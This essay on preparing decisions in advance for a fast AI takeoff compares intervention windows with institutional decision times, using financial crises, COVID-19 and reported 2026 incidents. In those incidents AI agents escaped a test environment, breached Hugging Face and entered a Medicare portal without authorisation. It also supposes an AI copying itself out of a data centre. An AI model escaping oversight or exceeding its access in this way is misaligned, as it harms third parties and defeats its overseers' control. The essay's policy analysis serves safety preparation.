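# Preparing decisions in advance for an AI takeoff too fast for ordinary deliberation

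## Why a short window makes preparation matter

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it. The idea is that once AI systems can do the work of the people who build them, each generation helps build a better successor, which then does the same. Nobody knows whether this will happen or how long it would last. But governments and companies usually need months or years to settle a serious question, and a takeoff might leave them much less time, which is why there is interest in deciding some things beforehand.

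The worry has moved from philosophy into policy in little more than a decade. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to prepare for a period in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Centre for the Governance of AI's summary of the paper cites Anthropic's report in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. A few thousand people now do frontier AI research, and because software is easy to copy, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

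### How fast a takeoff could be

The usual classification of takeoff speeds comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his account, takeoff begins when a machine matches the intellectual ability of an ordinary adult who has the tools and information available in a developed country. It ends when the machine reaches "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intelligence of present-day humanity.

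Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries. Governments can try one policy after another, universities can train new experts, and most earlier preparations go out of date as better solutions turn up. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, which gives people time to apply the systems they already have but not to build new ones. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and people may not notice it at all. In such a takeoff, he writes, "humanity's fate essentially depends on preparations previously put in place". At the slower end of that range, people might still manage some simple act, which he compares to opening the nuclear suitcase, but they would have had to plan anything more elaborate in advance.

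Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reach a related conclusion about safety research. In a slow takeoff, many people would join the effort late and might do hundreds of times as much work as had been done before. Few people would join late in a fast takeoff, so each piece of early work matters more. They count takeoffs lasting anywhere from days to months as fast, whereas Bostrom's scale classes a three-month takeoff as moderate.

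Why would anyone expect speed? *Superintelligence 6* (2014), the researcher Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the book, sets out Bostrom's reasoning around one ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise steeply after the crossover, his term for the point at which the system itself begins to supply most of that effort. If recalcitrance does not rise along with it, growth accelerates.

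How long a takeoff would last is a separate question from when it would begin. The title of a November 2026 update by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the intelligence explosion in 2027 (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). Someone could accept that date and expect a gradual takeoff, or expect a takeoff that starts decades from now and takes a week.

Takeoff speed is also only a rough guide to how long people have to act. A more useful measure is the intervention window, the time from the start of a dangerous development to the point after which a given response no longer works. The window depends on the response as well as the development. Suppose an AI system is copying itself out of a company's data centre. Cutting the network connection works until the first complete copy has left, while hunting down the copies may work for longer. A two-year takeoff can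 therefore contain a window of one afternoon, so moderate takeoffs can pose the problem that Bostrom attributed to fast ones. Axios headlined Olson's (2026) report on Chan and colleagues' paper *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

The most serious possible outcome after a window closes is loss of control. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. He stresses the difference between these two cases, because a response plan can help if regaining control is extremely costly, but if it is impossible, only earlier work to harden infrastructure and prevent the situation is useful. He also warns that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions.

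### Why institutions need so long

An institution's decision time is the time it needs to detect a problem, verify it, deliberate, authorise a response and carry it out. Each step can be slow for good reasons. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the example of the first COVID vaccines in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on emergency authorisation for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. One possible cause is a rule requiring the agency to announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. This notice gives outsiders time to read the evidence and raise objections, and few people would want to abolish it in an ordinary year. During the pandemic, it may have delayed the decision by days, even though the agency was already trying to hurry.

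Other delays are longer. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even superintelligent help would greatly shorten the negotiations. Political terms last years. Replacing a chief executive can take months or more.

Their central claim is that these schedules will stay roughly the same while technology accelerates. They think it more likely than not that AI that can replace human researchers would produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less. New weapons, new ways of seizing power and disputes over the status of digital minds would then require hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. To show how this would affect judgement, they imagine the last century's technology arriving when it did, but with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. They also imagine the Cuban missile crisis at ten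 times the speed, so that it lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

A century of progress in a decade is a much weaker assumption than a takeoff lasting hours, and it counts as moderate on Bostrom's scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse can therefore argue for preparation without assuming his most dramatic scenario, but they ask people to prepare for a broader problem, a long run of hurried decisions, one of which might be about a runaway AI system.

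### The substitution argument

The same reasoning applies to a fire drill. Suppose (the figures are invented) that smoke makes an office staircase impassable four minutes after a fire starts. Forty people who have never thought about fire need ten minutes to work out whether the alarm is real, agree on a way down and find someone to help a colleague who uses a wheelchair. Fire doors can lengthen the window by holding back the smoke, while a drill shortens the time people need to decide. The staff settle nearly everything beforehand, so in a real fire they only have to hear the bell and walk out, which takes two minutes. Those two minutes are the prepared decision time, meaning the decision time that remains once people have settled everything they can in advance.

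Written out in steps, the argument for an AI takeoff runs as follows.

1. The window is short. For some dangerous developments, the intervention window is shorter than the decision time of the institutions that would have to respond.
2. Those institutions can do part of the work of deciding early, and enough of it that the remainder fits inside the window.
3. The early work will still fit the event when it comes.
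4. People will actually use the prepared response.

Preparation makes a timely response possible when ordinary deliberation would take too long, because people can do the work early that nobody will have time to do later.

The first two premises compare lengths of time. If *W* is the window, *D* the decision time and *P* the prepared decision time, the argument needs *D* > *W* and *P* ≤ *W*. Saving some time may not help at all. An office that cuts its decision time from ten minutes to five still decides too late to use the staircase. Arithmetic can't settle the premises about fit and use, and most objections to preparation concern those premises.

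Some researchers, however, doubt that the window would be short. Brundage (2015) describes the doubts of three of them in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, his review of Bostrom's book. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills with no single place to improve them all, so one project would be unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Grace found little evidence that extra funding speeds up a technology. She examined renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply in the early 1980s but measures of progress barely changed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, suspected that growing complexity might one day stall AI research. He has since co-written Chan and colleagues' paper, which keeps some doubts. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*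 (2026), the paper lists hardware limits, the difficulty of fully automating research, and diminishing returns as things that could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

If those who doubt a fast takeoff are right, there will be enough time for ordinary deliberation. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much preparation has few downsides if it turns out to be unnecessary, and that it is too late to buy home insurance once smoke is coming under the kitchen door. Their argument is strong for inexpensive preparations, such as training officials, but weaker for a permanent legal power to shut down data centres, which has downsides even if no takeoff ever happens.

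Some of the work has to wait for events. If an incident happens in June, the most anyone can do in March is choose the tests for verifying it and decide who will run them. But some decisions can only be made early. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing, before either has superintelligence, that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both have reason to sign, since a guaranteed 20% of power and resources afterwards is worth more to them than a 20% chance of everything, but a side that has already won no longer has that reason.

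The same example shows how the premise about use can fail. People may agree to a response in calm conditions, then abandon it under pressure because carrying it out is frightening, expensive or no longer in their interest. The usual remedy is precommitment, a promise or rule that people adopt in advance to bind their later choices. In the case of the two powers, the precommitment would have to bind a winner who had a strong incentive to escape it and a great deal of new power to do so.

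Misfires cast doubt on the premise about fit. A misfire is a prepared response that a false alarm sets off, or one that is wrong for the real event. Staff trained by fire drills may evacuate because of burnt toast, or take the practised route down a staircase that is on fire. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that because nobody knows quite what form advanced AI will take, specific research done today may not help with the problem that eventually arrives. False alarms also weaken the premise about use, because after several of them some people ignore the next alarm.

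Lock-in is harder to place. It is a state in which nobody can reverse a decision or a power, or can do so only with great difficulty or harm. It is partly another objection about fit, because an emergency measure may suit the first week of a crisis but be badly wrong by the second year, when it is still in force. But even if all four premises are true, lock-in could make preparation a mistake. The argument concludes that a timely response becomes possible, but doesn't establish that the response is worth having, given what it may leave behind. Someone who fears permanent emergency powers can therefore accept every premise and still object to preparation.

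### Four kinds of preparation

"Preparation" covers several different things, which shorten different parts of the decision time. In an office fire plan, the fire bell is a trigger, a condition agreed in advance that starts a response or obliges someone to decide on one. The fire warden's power to order everyone out without first phoning the managing director is a standing authority. The agreed route and the practice walk are a rehearsed decision, a choice that people have already argued through and tried out. The unlocked doors and the extinguishers are capacities, which must exist before any decision about using them can have much effect.

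Agreeing on a trigger in advance avoids arguments about whether it is time to act. Self-executing triggers start the response with no further human decision, while human-confirmed triggers require a named person to agree first. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidental losses of control, modelled on trading halts in stock markets and emergency shutdowns in nuclear reactors, but deliberate, authorised escalation if an AI system is actively working against its overseers. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a looser trigger, an agreed marker for the start of the intelligence explosion, mainly to prevent arguments about whether it has begun.

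Standing authority is legal power, granted before an emergency, to act when one occurs. It saves the time officials would otherwise spend finding or creating that power. China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response and rescue, and rebuilding. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) proposes fitting AI into the first two, with tests for dangerous capabilities, thresholds on the results, and safety measures planned for each threshold. If a system crossed a threshold, that would trigger action under a law already in place. Pre-delegation can save more time by giving a subordinate permission in advance to make a decision that normally belongs to a superior.

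Rehearsal shortens deliberation because decision-makers have already considered the choice and know roughly what the drawbacks of each option are. Capacities mostly shorten detection and execution. According to InfoCom, Chan and colleagues propose placing auditors inside the leading AI companies and requiring the companies to report how much research they have automated. Both measures would help a government see a takeoff starting. Chan and colleagues also want someone to be able to stop high-stakes experiments, which requires both the legal power and the technical means to do so.

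The four kinds of preparation depend to different degrees on the premise about fit. Training inspectors or building tools for verifying agreements requires far fewer assumptions about what the event will look like than writing a trigger or rehearsing a particular shutdown. This seems to be the reasoning behind a strategy from RAND, an American think tank, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*. Because so much about the next phase is unknown, RAND recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, for instance on regulatory expertise and on tracking who is using how much computing power. The strategy still includes "break-glass plans" for crises.

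## Comparing the window with the time a decision takes

Preparation becomes necessary when the intervention window is shorter than the time an institution needs to decide and act. This threshold is therefore much shorter for a company that can switch off its own servers in an afternoon than for a parliament that would first have to pass a law. Anyone who can estimate a few durations can work out the threshold for a given institution and response.

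### Three cases

Call the decision time *T* and the prepared decision time *F* (the *D* and *P* of the substitution argument). *T* has five parts:

*T* = detection + verification + deliberation + authorisation + execution

Detection is the time from the start of the dangerous development until someone responsible notices it. *F* is the same sum after preparation has shortened the parts it can.

A window of length *W* can then fall in one of three places.

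- *W* ≥ *T*. The institution can respond in time without having prepared. Preparation is still useful, because it may make the response better or cheaper, but it isn't necessary.
- *F* ≤ *W* < *T*. A prepared institution responds in time and an unprepared one does not, so preparation decides the outcome.
- *W* < *F*. Even the prepared institution is too late. Only prevention, restrictions that were already in force, or automatic action can help.

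Automatic action helps in the last case because a self-executing trigger removes the time needed for deliberation and authorisation. Detection still takes time, and an automatic shutdown can't respond to something that no sensor has picked up.

Suppose a government agency needs 9 days to notice that an AI system is doing something dangerous, 3 to verify it, 30 to deliberate, 14 to get authorisation and 2 to act, so *T* is 58 days. If the agency debates the decision in advance and obtains standing authority, deliberation falls to 1 day and authorisation to half a day.

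*F* = 9 + 3 + 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 15.5 days

If the window is 90 days, the agency succeeds whether or not it has prepared. With a 30-day window it succeeds only if it has prepared, and with a 10-day window it fails either way. Preparation saves 42.5 days, nearly three quarters of the total. But detection, which took up less than a sixth of *T*, takes up more than half of *F*. Further rehearsal could save at most another day and a half. If better monitoring cut detection from 9 days to 2, *F* would fall to 8.5 days and the agency could also meet the 10-day window.

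Nobody knows *W* beforehand, so the agency has to use probabilities. The chance that its preparation changes the outcome is at most the chance that the window falls in the middle range, P(*F* ≤ *W* < *T*). Suppose it puts 20% on a window shorter than 15.5 days, 45% on one between 15.5 and 58, and 35% on one of 58 days or more. Then preparation has at most a 45% chance of changing the outcome, and less if the prepared response might not fit the event or officials might not use it. Someone confident that the window will last either a few hours or many years therefore has little reason to prepare a response that takes two weeks, however worried they are about AI.

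The sum only approximates how long a real decision takes. If staff start on a remedy while colleagues are still verifying the problem, the parts overlap and the sum overstates *T*. Deliberation can also end in a refusal and have to start again. And institutions tend to measure their speed from when the alarm is raised, whereas the window opens when the danger begins.

### How long institutions have taken

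The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The US Treasury sent Congress a rescue proposal on 20 September, and the House of Representatives rejected a version of it on 29 September. President George W. Bush signed a revised version, the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, on 3 October. Eighteen days is very fast for a law that made $700 billion available, but the Treasury did not buy shares in banks under it until 28 October, 43 days after Lehman failed.

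Treasury officials had done some of the deliberation five months early, in April 2008, when they wrote a "break the glass" plan for rescuing the banks. But they had not obtained the authority to carry it out, and Congress had not done its own deliberation.

In March 2023, US authorities took only a weekend to respond to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. The bank announced on Wednesday 8 March that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of securities. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank on Friday. On Sunday evening, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation announced that they would protect all its depositors and that the Federal Reserve would offer emergency loans to other banks. They wanted to act before business opened on Monday, which gave them about two and a half days from the closure. A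 new law passed as quickly as the one in 2008 would have come two weeks too late. Congress had already given them the powers they used, and it is hard to see how they could have met the deadline otherwise. The 2008 and 2023 crises differed in size and kind, though, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of standing authority.

Standing authority doesn't guarantee a fast decision, however. The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, some three weeks after the first known patients fell ill. International rules already allowed its Director-General to declare an emergency. His advisory committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree. Several members thought it too early, partly because the rules offered no intermediate option. The committee met again on 30 January, and the Director-General declared the emergency that day,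 30 days after the first report. Most of that month went on gathering evidence and deciding whether it was strong enough.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

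On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its systems. Staff connected that activity with the attack on 20 July, told Hugging Face and began containment. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July. By 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the main model. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version that it had missed.

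The window for keeping the agents out of Hugging Face was three days, from 8 July to 11 July. OpenAI's decision time, measured to the first containment, was 12 days, of which detection took 11. Even if OpenAI had rehearsed the decision perfectly and given a junior engineer full authority to make it, *F* would have been at least 11 days. This is the third case, and preparing the decision alone would not have moved it into the second.

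That calculation starts on 8 July, but OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages in an unintended way and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline the same day and fixed the weaknesses it had found, then resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time what the messages between agents meant. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

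The window was 14 days long, counted from 27 June, and detection in the narrow sense had already happened. OpenAI's responders could have used a trigger that required them to stop such tests and get a senior person's agreement before restarting them. The tests would probably have had to stay off for more than a brief period, because the agents got out in July by a different route from the one OpenAI had just closed. Whether anyone would have accepted that rule in June depends on how many harmless tests it would also have stopped.

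### The Australian Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, another OpenAI agent, which had been researching medical spending, gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal holds aggregate data, and neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

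OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, the company found it during a wider review of its agents' activity, which it had begun partly because of the Hugging Face breach in July. Without that earlier breach, OpenAI might have taken longer to find this one.

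OpenAI notified the Australian government on Thursday 10 September, 29 days after that internal record. At 2.42 am it emailed the address where the public can report security weaknesses to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The agency's cybersecurity team found the email at 2.12 pm on Friday, during a daily check of the inbox. The team began checking the claim on Monday, while work to strengthen the portal was also under way, and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. Asianet Newsable reports that Services Australia told the national cybersecurity centre the same day.

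The Prime Minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the officials who coordinate national cybersecurity heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September, Australian time, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). That was 97 days after the breach. Jose and Thomas's *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (2026) reports that he complained about OpenAI's delay but also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

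The 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email came after detection for OpenAI but were part of detection for the Australian government, which had not seen the breach itself and could not respond to something only OpenAI knew about. When an institution relies on another for warnings, its detection time includes the other's decision time.

The table compares these cases. The last two columns are in days and leave out later stages such as full shutdowns and new laws.

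| Case | Start | Detected | Decision or first response | Detection | Everything after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rescue law | 15 September 2008, Lehman fails | Same day | 3 October, President signs law | 0 | 18 |
| US bank weekend | 8 March 2023, bank announces loss | 9 March, run on the bank | 12 March, authorities protect depositors | 1 | 3 |
| WHO and COVID-19 | Early December 2019, first known patients fall ill | 31 December | 30 January 2020, emergency declared | About 21 | 30 |
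| Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's response | 8 July 2026, agents reach the internet | 19 July | 20 July, containment begins | 11 | 1 |
| Medicare breach, OpenAI's response | 19 June 2026, agent enters portal | By 12 August | 10 September, email to Services Australia | Up to 54 | At least 29 |
| Medicare breach, Services Australia's response | 19 June 2026, agent enters portal | 11 September | 15 September, agency confirms weakness | 84 | 4 |

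The length of a detection delay depends partly on the start date chosen. Someone who dated the 2008 crisis from the first mortgage failures of 2007 would find a long delay there too. Still, a bank run is hard to miss once it is under way, because customers are asking for their money. Neither of the two AI breaches was as obvious to the people who could have stopped it, and in both, detection took longer than anything else. Two incidents at one company can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that an official who prepares for AI emergencies by copying financial regulators may have strong powers without knowing when to use them.

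### Shortening detection

To shorten the days before anyone notices a problem, someone has to build monitoring and make sure its warnings reach a person who understands them. Legal powers and rehearsals do not reduce this delay.

Some of the tools for faster detection may already exist. OpenAI has an automatic system that reviews the actions of agents in its public products, but it did not use it on the agents in these tests. After the breach, OpenAI ran the system on records of those agents' actions and found that it would have flagged many dangerous ones. This is modest evidence, because OpenAI was evaluating its own system and already knew what to look for. If the finding is right, the 11 days that detection took were due more to where OpenAI had chosen to use the system than to the limits of the technology.

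Governments need more time than AI companies because they have to find out from outside what is happening in a company. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how well the US government could detect and respond to AI-related threats to national security, including a scenario in which an AI company loses control of a system that is automating its research. They recommend that the government regularly interview employees at the leading AI companies and place auditors there, like the resident inspectors at nuclear power stations. They also recommend at least one hotline with staff trained to recognise an AI emergency. In their fictional scenario, a few worried employees could warn the government but don't know whom to contact.

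The Medicare email is a good argument for the hotline. OpenAI's warning about what may have been the first known breach of a government website by an AI agent sat in an inbox for tips from the public for almost 36 hours. A monitored hotline would have saved that time, and more if its staff had known to call the Prime Minister's office. It would not have shortened the 83 days before the email. An auditor inside OpenAI might have, but only by noticing the breach before OpenAI did or by insisting on a quicker notification after 12 August.

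Monitoring also has to lead to action. On 27 June, OpenAI received an alert, and competent people investigated it and decided to continue. Wasil and colleagues recommend plans for particular scenarios, with "red lines" that determine when an emergency response starts, and regular drills to test whether the plans work.

### How long a takeoff might last

Some of the most explicit estimates of how long *W* would be in a takeoff come from Forethought, the research group that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, its researchers Davidson and Houlden model a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI algorithms and data. They estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would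 compress more than ten years into less than one. These are years of progress at the recent pace, which came from both better software and more computing power, but in the explosion software alone would have to supply all the progress.

These figures describe how much progress fits into a year. To estimate how long anyone would have to intervene, suppose that some danger depends on AI research and that, at the recent pace, it would take 120 days (also an invented figure) to go from its first sign to the point of no return. If research speeds up by a factor *s*, the window shrinks to 120/*s* days. The agency in the earlier example needs 58 days to decide if it is unprepared and 15.5 days if it is prepared.

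| Speed of research | Window | Result for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 120 days | In time, prepared or not |
| 3 times as fast | 40 days | In time only if prepared |
| 10 times as fast | 12 days | Too late, prepared or not |

The agency must prepare once research runs about 2.1 times as fast as now (120/58), and its preparations stop being enough at about 7.7 times (120/15.5). In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, which crosses both thresholds, one generation of AI speeds up a company's research by two to three times, and preliminary estimates for the next generation put the speedup at ten times. The agency's preparations could therefore be enough for an emergency with the first generation but not for one with the next.

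This calculation leaves out several things. Research that averages three times the recent pace over a year may run much faster in some months than in others. Officials could shorten *T* by using AI to check evidence and draft options, although this would do little for a committee that can't agree. Some windows also depend little on the pace of research. For example, how quickly an AI system can copy itself out of a data centre depends more on its access and network connection.

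In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, their summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Davidson and Houlden call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and say that they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. The summary also reports an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what a very large explosion might involve. It could begin with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, and end with 30 million superintelligent ones at 120 times human speed. At that final speed, each of them could do the equivalent of 60 days of thinking in the half day that the agency allows for authorisation.

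*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes an explosion of similar length, with AI going from superhuman coding to superintelligence in less than a year. The date of the explosion also matters, because preparation takes time. The group's November 2026 update still puts it in 2027. Australia's government plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law that year, which is quick for legislation but could be late if the forecast is right.

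Other work gives reasons to expect a slower takeoff. Forethought's *Our research*, which lists the group's papers with their abstracts, includes several on what might slow it down. Eth and Davidson consider the months it takes to train an AI system from scratch. If each new generation required that wait, slow institutions could use the time to examine the previous one, and a 58-day decision might fit within it. But Eth and Davidson also think developers could find ways around the delay. Ord argues that the most extreme kind of growth, in which capability heads towards infinity at a fixed date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. It requires the time for each round of AI improving AI to shrink rapidly towards zero. In a separate paper, Davidson expects shortages of training data to slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

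Outside this group, some people expect the whole process to take years or decades. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicted in 2018 that the world economy would double over four years before it doubled in one. He called this a slow takeoff, although it would be the fastest economic growth in history. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, because people and organisations adopt new technologies slowly. In their view, most decisions about AI belong to the first case, and ordinary lawmaking can handle them.

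They may well be right about the economy as a whole, but a slow transition can still include short windows. Hugging Face had three days between the agents' arrival on the internet and the breach, in a year when people still wrote research priorities and met to discuss them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The AI tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. So an official who rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion still has short windows to prepare for, though fewer of them and probably with less at stake.

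### What each window length requires

The recorded cases give rough values for *T*. Officials with existing powers took between three days and a month to decide after noticing a problem, or less when the danger was inside their own systems. Congress took 18 days to pass a new law in an extreme emergency, and most laws take far longer. Under nuclear command procedures, a president has only minutes to decide. The table below uses these durations to sort what has to exist before the event from what can wait. Its boundaries are approximate, and for an institution that is slow to detect problems, the row above its own is a better guide.

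| Window | Which case usually applies | What must already be in place | What can wait for the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | *W* < *F* for any response that needs a meeting | Continuous automatic monitoring; automatic shutdown, or someone on duty with permission to act alone; restrictions already in force, such as no internet access during tests; strong protection against theft of the model | Finding the cause, telling the public, deciding when to restart |
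| Days to weeks | *F* ≤ *W* < *T* if monitoring works, otherwise *W* < *F* | Monitoring inside the companies; a warning line that trained staff watch at all hours; agreed triggers; standing authority; rehearsed options; people who can verify a technical claim | Choosing among the rehearsed options, adjusting them to the facts |
| Months | *W* ≥ *T* for existing powers, *F* ≤ *W* < *T* for most new laws | Auditors or regular interviews that show how fast research is moving; draft legislation; a named body in charge; working contacts with other governments | Full deliberation on existing powers, a legislature's debate on the draft |
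| Years | *W* ≥ *T* for most responses, though some treaties take longer | Officials who understand the technology; reliable measures of AI progress; early talks on any agreement that rivals would refuse to sign once one of them was ahead | Most legislation, new institutions, detailed plans for particular emergencies |

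## Choosing between a prepared decision and a prepared capacity

A government can prepare for an AI emergency by deciding now what it will do, or by building the means to decide well when the emergency comes. A town below a dam has the same choice. It can adopt a rule that everyone leaves once the water reaches a set level, or it can keep a hydrologist on call, with a direct line to the dam and the power to order an evacuation. The rule works within minutes at any hour. The hydrologist needs longer, but she may notice that the evacuation road is about to flood.

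A prepared decision might be an agreed order to disconnect any AI system that copies itself to outside computers. A prepared capacity consists of staff, information channels, legal powers and technical tools. Standing authority counts as capacity because it permits officials to act but leaves open what they will do.

The main attraction of prepared decisions is speed. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends off-the-shelf tools for AI crises, such as pre-negotiated treaties, so that states can act quickly if, for example, someone uses AI to make a biological weapon. The drawback is that somebody has to correctly guess what the crisis will be.

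### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in detail for starting with capacity. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They want governments to hold back from heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. They make four assumptions.

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years. By this they mean AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
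2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock don't argue for the first assumption. In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) asks readers to grant only some possibility within 15 years or so. The case for a prepared capacity rests on the second and fourth assumptions. If people knew what was coming, they could write the right rules today, and if institutions were quick to build, a government could wait until it knew more.

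Some libertarian writers would leave AI largely to the market, with governments enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock have some sympathy with this, and think excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. But they suggest that transformative AI could matter as much militarily as nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy. If some regulation is coming anyway, even companies that dislike it have a reason to want capable regulators, because an unprepared government may regulate harshly or incompetently.

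Winter and Bullock also oppose strict rules now, such as a ban on AI research or a licensing system under which companies could develop only systems already proven safe, mainly because they think governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992, Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, California would have needed a second law to correct the $100 million threshold.

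Two examples aren't enough to show that early rules usually fail. The California example also partly reflects a drafting problem, since Winter and Bullock would fix it by letting a regulator set and update the definition. Still, a rule written before a takeoff would have to keep working through much faster change than SB 1047 would have faced.

They claim that it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test AI and share information, and design powers that are flexible and lawful. Governments that wait until the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. Governments therefore have to finish building capacity, or nearly so, before the intervention window opens.

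Many of Winter and Bullock's proposals are meant to supply information. Developers of the most advanced models would report sensitive details, such as safety test results, to a federal agency and publish the rest. The Biden administration proposed a similar reporting rule, which Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. The government dropped it after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Auditors would check the companies' claims, and a new federal law would protect employees who warn the government of a serious danger, even if nobody has broken the law. The government would also test models itself, exchange results with allies, and set voluntary security standards to make models harder to steal. A reserve corps of private-sector experts could advise it in an emergency. Congress would leave state AI laws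 alone until it had decided on a federal approach to replace them.

The programme is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would have governments spend an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital on it. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing could be worth its cost, because so much is at stake. This is a good argument against spending too little, but it doesn't help much with choosing between measures, because people who can test a frontier model are scarce. An agency that assigns them to a project with a 5% chance of success can't also use them on one with a 50% chance.

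### Three capacities and what they cost

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), identifies three capacities the US government needs. Situational awareness is the ability to monitor what AI systems can do and understand what this means for national security and society. Policy agility is the ability to change policies quickly when a risk materialises. Incident response is the ability to contain the damage from an AI incident.

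These capacities roughly match the parts of the decision time. Situational awareness shortens detection and verification, policy agility shortens deliberation and authorisation, and incident response shortens execution. A government that builds only one may gain little. Egan and colleagues consider even perfect awareness meaningless if the government can't act on it.

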